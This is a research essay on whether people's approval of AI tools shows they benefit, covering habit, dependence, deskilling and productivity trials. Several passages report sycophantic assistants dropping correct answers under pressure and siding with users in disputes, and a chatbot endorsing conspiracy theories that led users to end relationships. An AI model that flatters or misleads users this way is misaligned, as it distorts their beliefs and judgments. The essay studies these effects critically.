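Support did not always recover after a change, although it should have if people simply favoured whatever was in place. Gothenburg raised its peak charge by 22% in 2015, and support fell and kept falling. Stockholm raised its peak charge by 75% in 2016 and extended charging to a busy bypass. Support for the existing charges, now more expensive, dropped from over 70% to 60%, while support for charging on the bypass rose from 47% to 53% once charging began there.

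Bergen, in Norway, shows a similar contrast over thirty years. When the city opened a ring of toll booths in 1986, 13% of people were in favour. Within a year 50% were, which one researcher at the time attributed to visible road improvements and the absence of the queues people had feared. In February 2016 the city raised the rush-hour toll by 80% and cut it by 24% at other times. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports five telephone surveys of at least 600 residents each. Support did not rise overall, even though drivers saved more than 7,000 hours of delay a day.

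Support tended to be higher in the boroughs where delays had fallen most, as one would expect if residents were judging the toll by what it did for them. This is the best evidence in the road studies that people sometimes learn from experience whether something benefits them. Comparing groups that benefited by different amounts is also a better test than looking at a citywide average. A software company, for example, could compare acceptance across departments that gained different amounts of time from an AI assistant. If acceptance rose equally in all of them, time saved was probably not the reason.

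### Approval within days

Status quo bias was the explanation left over in Gothenburg, so studies that leave little time for anything else to happen are helpful. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes three by the psychologist Kristin Laurin. In San Francisco, Laurin used Facebook advertisements to survey residents about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. People who answered on the Tuesday after the ban took effect were more favourable to it than those who answered on the Tuesday before.

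Laurin also surveyed smokers in Ontario twice around the start of a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who answered the second survey after the ban began gave lower estimates than before of how much of their smoking they had done in these places. Those who answered it just before the ban did not revise their estimates. Laurin interprets this as the first group playing down how much the ban would affect them.

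The third study surveyed the same Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after. Attitudes to his presidency became more favourable once it began, even among those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The change seemed to come from the presidency feeling more real.

Nobody could have learned much in a few days about how a presidency or a bottle ban would affect their lives. The San Francisco study compared different people, who may have differed in other ways, but the inauguration study questioned the same people repeatedly, so its result is harder to attribute to such differences. Laurin attributes all three results to rationalization, and had found in earlier work that people rationalize what they feel stuck with. Research on road pricing that Eliasson cites fits this account, since it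 finds that people view a charge more favourably if they believe it is inevitable.

### Whether the earlier judgment was the distorted one

A rise in acceptance without new information shows that the earlier judgment, the later one, or both depended on something other than the facts, but it doesn't show which. People may judge a policy too favorably once they have it, or they may have judged it too harshly before.

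Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) argue for the second possibility in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. They analysed survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more. Becker (2025) explains that the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat-belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands. In the experiments, people in Britain and Germany gave their views on measures such as a vaccine mandate or a tax on meat. Half heard that the measure was about to begin, and the other half heard that it had been in force for a year.

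People resisted a measure more before it took effect than afterward, whatever they thought of the issue itself. Granulo and colleagues attribute this to a shift in attention. Before a change, people think mostly about what they personally will lose, such as a habit or a convenience. Once the change is complete, they think less about those losses and more about the gains to society. When the researchers stressed a measure's social benefits in advance, people resisted it less.

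This seriously challenges the view that the first reaction is the honest one. A driver who thinks only of the toll, and never of the quieter street outside her children's school, has an incomplete view of the policy. But the finding is that people focus on their losses beforehand, which they can do without overestimating them. The participants who were told that a measure had been in force for a year hadn't lived under it either, so a sentence in a questionnaire was enough to produce the difference. As BPS Research Digest's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* points out, the studies also did not account for trust in government, which might change how strongly people react.

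If people think less about their own losses and more about the good of society after a policy begins, their later approval may be a fairer judgment of the policy but a worse guide to whether it benefits them personally. Gothenburg's residents could reasonably have accepted a charge they thought the city needed, even though it left most of them worse off. That explanation rarely applies when a user approves of an AI tool that drafts her letters, since most of the gains and losses are her own.

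### From policies to products people can leave

Laurin's explanation depends on people feeling stuck, so rationalization of that kind should be weaker for products. Most people can stop using a chatbot, but opponents of the rush-hour charge for driving into central Stockholm can only pay it, drive less or learn to live with it. The studies of policies therefore probably overstate how much acceptance of an ordinary app would rise by itself.

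Being free to leave doesn't remove every cause of acceptance, though. The participants in the holiday experiment came to prefer destinations because they believed they had chosen them. A subscriber who renews each month has more such choices to justify than a driver does. Defaults and repeated exposure also work without compulsion. A person may see an AI button in her word processor hundreds of times before she presses it, and by then she may regard it as a normal part of the program.

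People also have to know that they can leave. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over how it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept the change or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that excluded Copilot and that customers saw only if they began to cancel. A subscriber who believed she had to take Copilot or lose her word processor had nearly as little choice as a Stockholm driver, so her renewal is weak evidence that she wanted the assistant.

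The insurance clerk whose employer installed an AI assistant is in the same position, and so is anyone who must use one to get a service she needs from a school, hospital or tax office. The road studies closely match these cases, and a rise in acceptance of 15 or 20 points in the first year would not be surprising even if the system did nothing for its users.

A company can measure part of this effect by timing its surveys as Laurin did. Suppose it tells all its staff about a new AI assistant and then switches it on for a random half of them. Before the switch, 40% of each half are in favour. The next morning, before anyone has used the assistant for real work, support is 50% among those who have it and still 40% among those who are waiting. A month later, the figures are 55% and 40%. Of the 15-point rise, 10 points came before anyone had evidence of what the assistant could do, and at most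 5 can reflect a month of learning about it. Even those 5 may include some habituation. By then, a user who has fully adapted to the assistant may also find it hard to work without it.

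## Habit, dependence and the loss of alternatives

A user who finds it hard to work without an AI assistant is right to think she is better off keeping it, but she may still be worse off than if she had never started using it. Use can make an assistant more valuable to her either because she gets more out of it or because she gets less out of the alternatives, and her acceptance can rise in both cases.

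Suppose Marek starts talking over his day with a chatbot instead of phoning friends. At first his wellbeing is 8 out of 10 without the chatbot and 9 with it. After a year in which his friendships decline, it is 4 without the chatbot and 7 with it. The benefit of keeping the chatbot has grown from 1 point to 3, and he would want far more money to give it up, even though his wellbeing has fallen from 8 before he had it to 7 now.

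### A model of habit

Economists often model a habit as a stock of past use, which builds up when someone uses a product and runs down when she stops. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, use this rule:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Here ρ is the share that carries over from one period to the next. In their model, the stock can change how much a person gains from using the product now. It can also raise or lower her well-being directly, whether or not she uses the product. A simplified version, without prices or diminishing returns, fits Marek's case:

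well-being = 8 − 4 × stock + (1 + 2 × stock) × use

Use is 1 in a month when he talks to the chatbot and 0 in a month when he doesn't. The −4 represents his declining friendships, and the 2 represents his growing need for the chatbot's company. If half the stock carries over each month, the stock almost reaches 1 after a year of constant use.

| Months of use so far | Stock | Well-being without the chatbot | Well-being with it | Advantage of using it |
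|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

If Marek stops using the chatbot for a month after a year of use, his well-being drops from 7 to 4, and he may take this as proof that the chatbot is good for him. If he stays off it, his well-being rises to 6 in the second month and 7 in the third. From the fourth month he is better off than if he had kept using it, but he needs eight months to make up the well-being he lost by quitting.

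With 0 in place of the −4, the same formula describes a harmless habit. A woman who learns over a year to get more out of a spreadsheet program might stay at 8 without it and rise from 9 to 11 with it. Her advantage from using it triples, like Marek's, so she would make the same choices and want the same price for giving it up. The rise that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the price of a month without AI could therefore reflect either kind of habit.

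A self-control problem is different. Allcott and colleagues represent it as a temptation that affects a person's choice at the moment of use but not their judgment beforehand. In the morning, Marek may think that a second hour with the chatbot would leave him 1 point worse off, because he would lose sleep. If temptation adds 2 points to the value he puts on that hour at eleven at night, he carries on. He then uses the chatbot more than he thinks he should, and he might pay for a timer that stops him.

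But Marek can end up worse off even without a self-control problem. In every row of the table, using the chatbot is better for him that month than not using it. He makes a mistake only if he ignores how using it this month will affect later months.

### Paying people to cut back

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested for both habit and self-control problems in about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Separately, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps.

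| Period | Effect on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks of payment | 56 minutes less (39%) |
| Next three weeks, without payment | 19 minutes less |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |
| Twelve weeks with the limit tool | 22 minutes less (16%) |

Being paid to use the apps less for three weeks led people to use them less even after the payments ended, which is evidence of habit. People's use of the limit tool is evidence of a self-control problem. The tool was optional, but 78% of those who had it set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

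Participants also behaved somewhat like Marek. They correctly predicted that cutting back would reduce their later use. But when the researchers told them about the payments three weeks in advance, they cut back beforehand by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account.

Using the model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. That is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits, because habit makes each day's overuse increase the next day's. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand and habits behave, and the effect varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.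 They also note that people can overuse a product and still gain a great deal from it.

A better test of whether a product makes people worse off is to have some of them stop using it completely. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two such trials before the 2020 American election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Because both groups took a break, participants could not easily guess which was the comparison group.

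The longer break from Facebook improved people's emotional state, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Both effects are small compared with the average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis, which improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. They are also effects of replacing one app largely with others, since participants spent most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, on other apps.

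Still, these were regular users, and a break they received $25 a week to take left them feeling slightly better on average. Anyone who took their continued use as proof of benefit would have expected them to feel worse. Mood is only part of well-being, however, and people may reasonably accept a little more anxiety to keep in touch with their family.

Researchers could run both experiments with AI by offering users of a companion chatbot a limit tool and seeing how many keep using the tool, and by paying a random group to stop for six weeks. But a short break can mislead when people's alternatives recover slowly. Marek would have been worse off throughout a six-week trial, even though he would have been better off never having started. To detect that kind of loss, researchers have to follow people who never used the chatbot, or pay users to stop for long enough to rebuild what they lost.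 The Facebook result weakens the argument from acceptance more than its size suggests, because people felt better even without years to recover.

### Chatbots and human company

In the year-long panel that began with five weeks of assigned chatbot use, dependence rose while positive attitudes to AI fell. Suh and colleagues measured dependence with five questions, scored from 5 to 20 in total. The average rose from 6.01 at the start to 6.33 after five weeks and 6.87 a year later. One would expect dependence to rise and positive attitudes to fall if many participants were in Marek's position.

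These results only weakly support that reading. An average of 6.87 is still close to the bottom of the scale, and only 41% of participants became more dependent. Participants asked to use a chatbot every day were not reliably more dependent a year later than the others. On a separate measure of problematic use, covering things such as losing sleep and hiding chatbot use from family, just 7 of 114 people scored above the midpoint.

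The purpose of use also mattered more than the amount. People who used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties reported more problematic use. Using AI for these purposes explained much more of the link between earlier motives and later problems than frequency of use did. However, Suh and colleagues measured purpose and problems in the same survey, so the problems may have come first. They also point out that heavy use can be purposeful and controlled. When the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described dependence, they similarly mentioned not just frequent use but also using chatbots whether or not the situation called for it, and feeling distressed when they could not use them.

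A randomized trial gives better evidence of people wanting a chatbot more as they enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an AI model to make it more or less likely to befriend its users. They then assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

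On a 100-point scale, users at first found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, users felt sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. They did not find those versions more helpful. Conversations with them briefly lifted users' mood, but after a month, users of the friendly versions had no better emotional or social health than users of the distant ones.

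Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Friendliness caused only a few of these cases, about one extra case for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one. Much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. That may be an ordinary reaction to something ending, but it suggests that surveys can miss attachment until people face a loss.

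Wanting to talk to a chatbot would matter less if people kept turning to their friends as well. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss a personal issue and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

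| Topic of the conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Talking to ChatGPT about impersonal matters had almost no effect, so familiarity with the product does not explain the change. Learning might explain it, because in Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, people rated an AI's emotional support more highly after five minutes of using it than they had expected to, including people who had asked for a human. But learning that AI is good company is no reason to think less of human company, and the share who would choose a human fell by 10 points in the group that talked about personal matters. The researchers did not test whether participants actually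 confided in friends less, or whether the change affected their well-being.

The alternatives can lose value even if people see their friends as often as before. In the longest of the five experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans were randomly assigned to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. At the end, users of the sycophantic AI spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral AI did, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

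Users of the sycophantic AI may have developed higher standards. Users of the neutral AI felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic AI. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. In another experiment, one conversation with the sycophantic AI made people expect that a friend or relative would need more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

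A separate group of 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They had not spent three weeks with it, so they could not have known that it left users less satisfied with the people around them. That effect was modest, about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers designed the dilemmas so that flattery could do harm. Even so, a developer who relied on this group's choice would have picked the AI that lowered users' satisfaction.

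### Losing skills and failing to gain them

People can lose skills through disuse, as they can lose friendships. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics had the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, the rate was 22.4% when the same doctors worked without it.

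When they worked with the AI, the figure was about 25%. Comparing only the two later figures would suggest that the AI was helping, and by then it probably was, but the doctors had found more before they had it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Still, a decline this large over three months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, is surprising enough to deserve a proper trial. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Upol Ehsan and others, which found that immediate improvements in performance could conceal a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment.

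Learners have less skill to lose, but they may fail to acquire it. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that neither group could use it for. They did not think they had learned less, so their approval would not have revealed the problem.

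A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and did not lower exam scores. The loss therefore came from how the students used AI rather than from AI itself. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reached a similar result in 2026 with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not reliably faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

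### Why spectacles are different

People depend on many tools without being harmed by them. A woman who has worn spectacles for twenty years would pay a great deal to keep them, but she is not an addict. Allcott and colleagues argue more generally that habit alone need not make anyone worse off, because it can reflect useful learning or investment.

A person can depend on a tool without being harmed by it. Her dependence is the difference between her life with the tool and her life if she lost it now. Whether the tool has harmed her depends on how her life compares with the one she would have had if she had never used it. Spectacles pass this test easily, because her eyesight without them is about as good as it would have been if she had never worn them, and with them she sees far better.

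Satellite navigation is a less clear case. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that drivers who had relied on it more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. Among 13 drivers tested again three years later, spatial memory had declined most in those who had used it most. The sample is very small, and even if the effect is real, a driver who reliably gets where she is going may have lost little she cares about.

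So losing a skill is not enough to show harm, but other facts help to distinguish Marek's case from the driver's. One is whether what was lost matters for its own sake. A friendship provides more than conversation, and on an objective list theory its decline is a loss even if the chatbot's conversation is better. Another is whether the person needs the lost skill to check the tool. A driver soon notices if her phone has taken her to the wrong town, whereas a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is also worse at noticing when the AI has missed one.

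The last is who controls the tool. The woman owns her spectacles and can buy another pair from any optician, but a company can change Marek's chatbot or raise its price. When he started, he would have left if the price had lowered his well-being by more than 1 point. After a year, the price could lower it by almost 3 points, from 7 to just over 4, before he left. Until then he would keep paying, and the company would record him as a loyal customer.

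The limit experiment suggests also checking whether an AI system's users want help to use it less. Many social media users would pay for a device that locked their apps every evening, but few people would pay for one that locked away their spectacles. If users want such help, their continued use is poor evidence that the system serves them. If they don't want it, they may be content for good reason, or they may be in Marek's position without knowing it.

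Employers can test for that when the possible loss is one of skill. A hospital could record how many growths each doctor finds before it introduces an AI system, then have every doctor work without the system one day a week. If the doctors find as many growths as before on those days, and more when they use the system, they benefit from relying on it and have kept their skill. If they find fewer than before both with and without the system, the hospital should not be reassured by how much they like it.

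## Studies that measure approval and outcomes together

Researchers have compared what people think of an AI system with how it affects them in several settings. Most of these studies randomly assign people to use a system, or one version of it, and record their opinion of it and a separate measure of how they fared. If approval is good evidence of benefit, people should prefer the versions that help them most. They did in some studies, but in others they preferred a less reliable version or believed in a benefit they had not received.

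### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

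Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a range of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Screen recordings suggest that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Practice did not clearly help, at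 least over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

Programmers care about more than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. A programmer who prefers 119 easy minutes to 100 hard ones may be right to keep the tool, as a hedonist would say. But if she has a deadline and keeps the tool because she thinks it saves her time, she is making a mistake that she has not corrected by using it.

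The slowdown also depended on who was using AI and for what. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that three AI features cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. METR's programmers knew their own code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. A reported saving of 20% would have been about right from a Google engineer but badly wrong from a programmer in METR's trial, so the report alone would not be enough to tell whether AI had saved time.

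### Later results with better tools

AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, which eventually covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time when they could use AI, and that 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are imprecise enough to be consistent with no effect, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026.

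METR trusts the new figures less than the earlier ones because programmers had become so reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Unlike a company's survey of its users, which mostly misses people who disliked the product, the trial mostly missed enthusiasts, so it probably understates how much AI helps.

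That conclusion assumes that enthusiasts gain more than other people, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt it. Across the two trials, though, programmers believed in AI's benefits both in early 2025, when it was slowing at least some of them down, and a year later, when it was probably speeding them up. If people approve of a tool in either case, their approval does little to show whether it is slowing them down or speeding them up.

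METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. This measures how much better one model is than the other, but not how either compares with working without AI. A company could also test approval by asking both groups to rate their model and checking whether the ratings differ as clearly as the results do.

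Programmers' own estimates of their gains have meanwhile become very large. In a survey of 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. But the median respondent estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher may build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not improve her project much.

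Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because much of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

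Whether AI has helped also depends on which result researchers count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which programmers using AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records covering 22,000 developers at companies that use the analytics firm Faros AI. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs and the number of failures per change all grew several times faster. A programmer may be right that AI helps her write code faster, even if it makes more work for the colleagues who review that code. She may also lose some of the time she gained when she reviews code they wrote with AI, and she is unlikely to think of that when asked to rate the tool.

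### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

A programmer can time a task, but people who discuss politics with a chatbot have no similarly simple way to check whether it is telling them what they want to hear. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied this by comparing four versions of one AI model, a baseline with no special instructions and three with different instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The mildly sycophantic version supported the user's views and criticized them gently, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

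They first tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. On a general-knowledge test without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%. The instructions therefore changed how well the model kept to a correct answer under pressure but hardly affected its accuracy otherwise.

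Naveed and Fain then ran two studies with human users, each of whom used only one version of the AI. In the first, 200 people discussed three contested proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, and rated the AI on five-point scales. In the second, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback from the AI. A separate AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being shown which version had given the feedback.

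| Version | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version | Average improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.64 higher | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 higher | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 higher | 0.24 |

People were least satisfied with the objective version, found it the least respectful, and trusted it less than the baseline. Yet it helped them write about as well as the other versions did. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, final emails written with its feedback scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the baseline's, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction. A company that dropped the objective version because of its ratings would have lost accuracy without improving its users' emails.

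Ratings of the other three versions also did not clearly differ. Users were no more satisfied with the strongly sycophantic version than with the baseline, although the sycophantic one was about 50 points less accurate under pressure. Naveed and Fain suggest that the baseline may already have been so agreeable that more flattery could add little approval. If so, the gap between accuracy and approval appears mainly when an assistant disagrees with people more than they are used to.

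However, the figures come from three separate settings. The people who rated the AI had not seen it keep or abandon a right answer, because the proposals they discussed had no right answer. Someone who favours a four-day week may reasonably dislike an assistant that keeps finding fault with the idea. The instructions also changed both the AI's tone and its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell which change people disliked. An assistant that disagreed more warmly might have been both accurate and popular.

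They also found that people became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, but in only 3.6% of those with the baseline. It can be hard to say whether this is a benefit, because losing confidence helps someone who was too sure of her opinion but harms someone whom the AI talked out of a well-founded view. Benefits are easier to judge in tasks that have a correct solution. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

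### Being told that you are in the right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people are affected when an AI tells them they were right in a dispute. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, such as one over household duties, on the side that users of an online forum had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either defended or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation.

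After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated the quality of the AI's answers 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a defence.

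Approval and influence did not always go together. In one experiment, people trusted the reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a similar result with 407 people who had to decide on a budget for a fictional city's flood barriers. Experts recommended the budget and an AI argued against it. Most people who had at first approved the budget then rejected it, whether the AI was warm or neutral. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI followed it more often, though they did not trust it more. The researchers designed the problem to have no correct answer, so the AI's advice was neither good nor bad. But given these results, a company cannot assume that users who report little trust in its system are safe from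 its bad advice.

The design of Cheng and colleagues' live conversations weakens their evidence about approval. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the non-sycophantic AI to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People therefore talked either to an AI that took their side or to one that condemned them, whatever they had done. The researchers didn't include a neutral AI because they had found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people feel guilty, and it is unsurprising that people preferred the AI that took their side.

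It is also uncertain whether a user who is less willing to apologize is worse off. Outsiders had judged the user to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the real ones. A woman whose brother has never repaid a loan may be right not to apologize for bringing it up. Even when an apology is due, it primarily benefits the other person, although an objective list theorist would add that the user has a stake in the friendship too. The researchers measured what people were willing to do just after the conversation and did not check whether they later made peace.

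The experiments are strong evidence that people approve of an AI that sides with them and that it sways their judgment, but weaker evidence that it harms them. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm. It included a neutral AI, and users of the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with the people around them.

### Thumbs up in real conversations

Participants in an experiment may not behave as they would at home. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for their own purposes. It found higher ratings for conversations with more potential to disempower users. It looked for three dangers: that the AI would distort a user's beliefs about reality, make her moral judgments for her, or take over decisions and actions that ought to express her own values. For example, a user who has Claude write every message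 she sends to her boyfriend risks the third.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out less relevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each danger in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot as severe. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in only about one conversation in 1,300.

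The ratings came from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Ratings were higher for all three dangers at the moderate and severe levels. They were also higher within each subject area, so the difference did not arise only because people rate relationship advice more generously than software help.

Among conversations in which harm seemed to have occurred, the share of thumbs up fell well below average where users had taken actions or made moral judgments that did not seem to be their own. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say that she regretted it. But the share stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people because of elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most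 of them still believed the theories.

A thumbs up is least reliable when an AI has misled the user, because users can mark an AI down only for harm they have noticed. Someone whom an AI has convinced that her neighbours are spying on her will not recognise the belief as harmful, and she may be grateful to the AI.

The low ratings for regretted actions are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The researchers would have missed a user who sent a damaging message and blamed the other person for the resulting quarrel, or one who realized her mistake a week later and never returned to the conversation.

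The grading is also a rough substitute for measuring harm. The AI's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person would call mild could still be graded moderate. More importantly, the grades measure the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred. A man who lets Claude word a difficult letter to his daughter may be unharmed, and pleased with the letter because it says exactly what he feels. People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The study shows that a thumbs up does little to rule out these dangers, but it doesn't show how often the users who gave one were worse off.

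### What students think they have learned

In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, Turkish students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did not realize that it had lowered their exam scores. Students whose chatbot gave hints thought they had done better in the exam than students who had practised without AI, although their scores were about the same.

Both groups had solved more of the practice problems than the students without AI, and they probably took this as a sign that they had learned more. A student who solves ten equations by herself has good evidence that she can solve equations, but ten correct answers are much weaker evidence when a chatbot has supplied the difficult steps.

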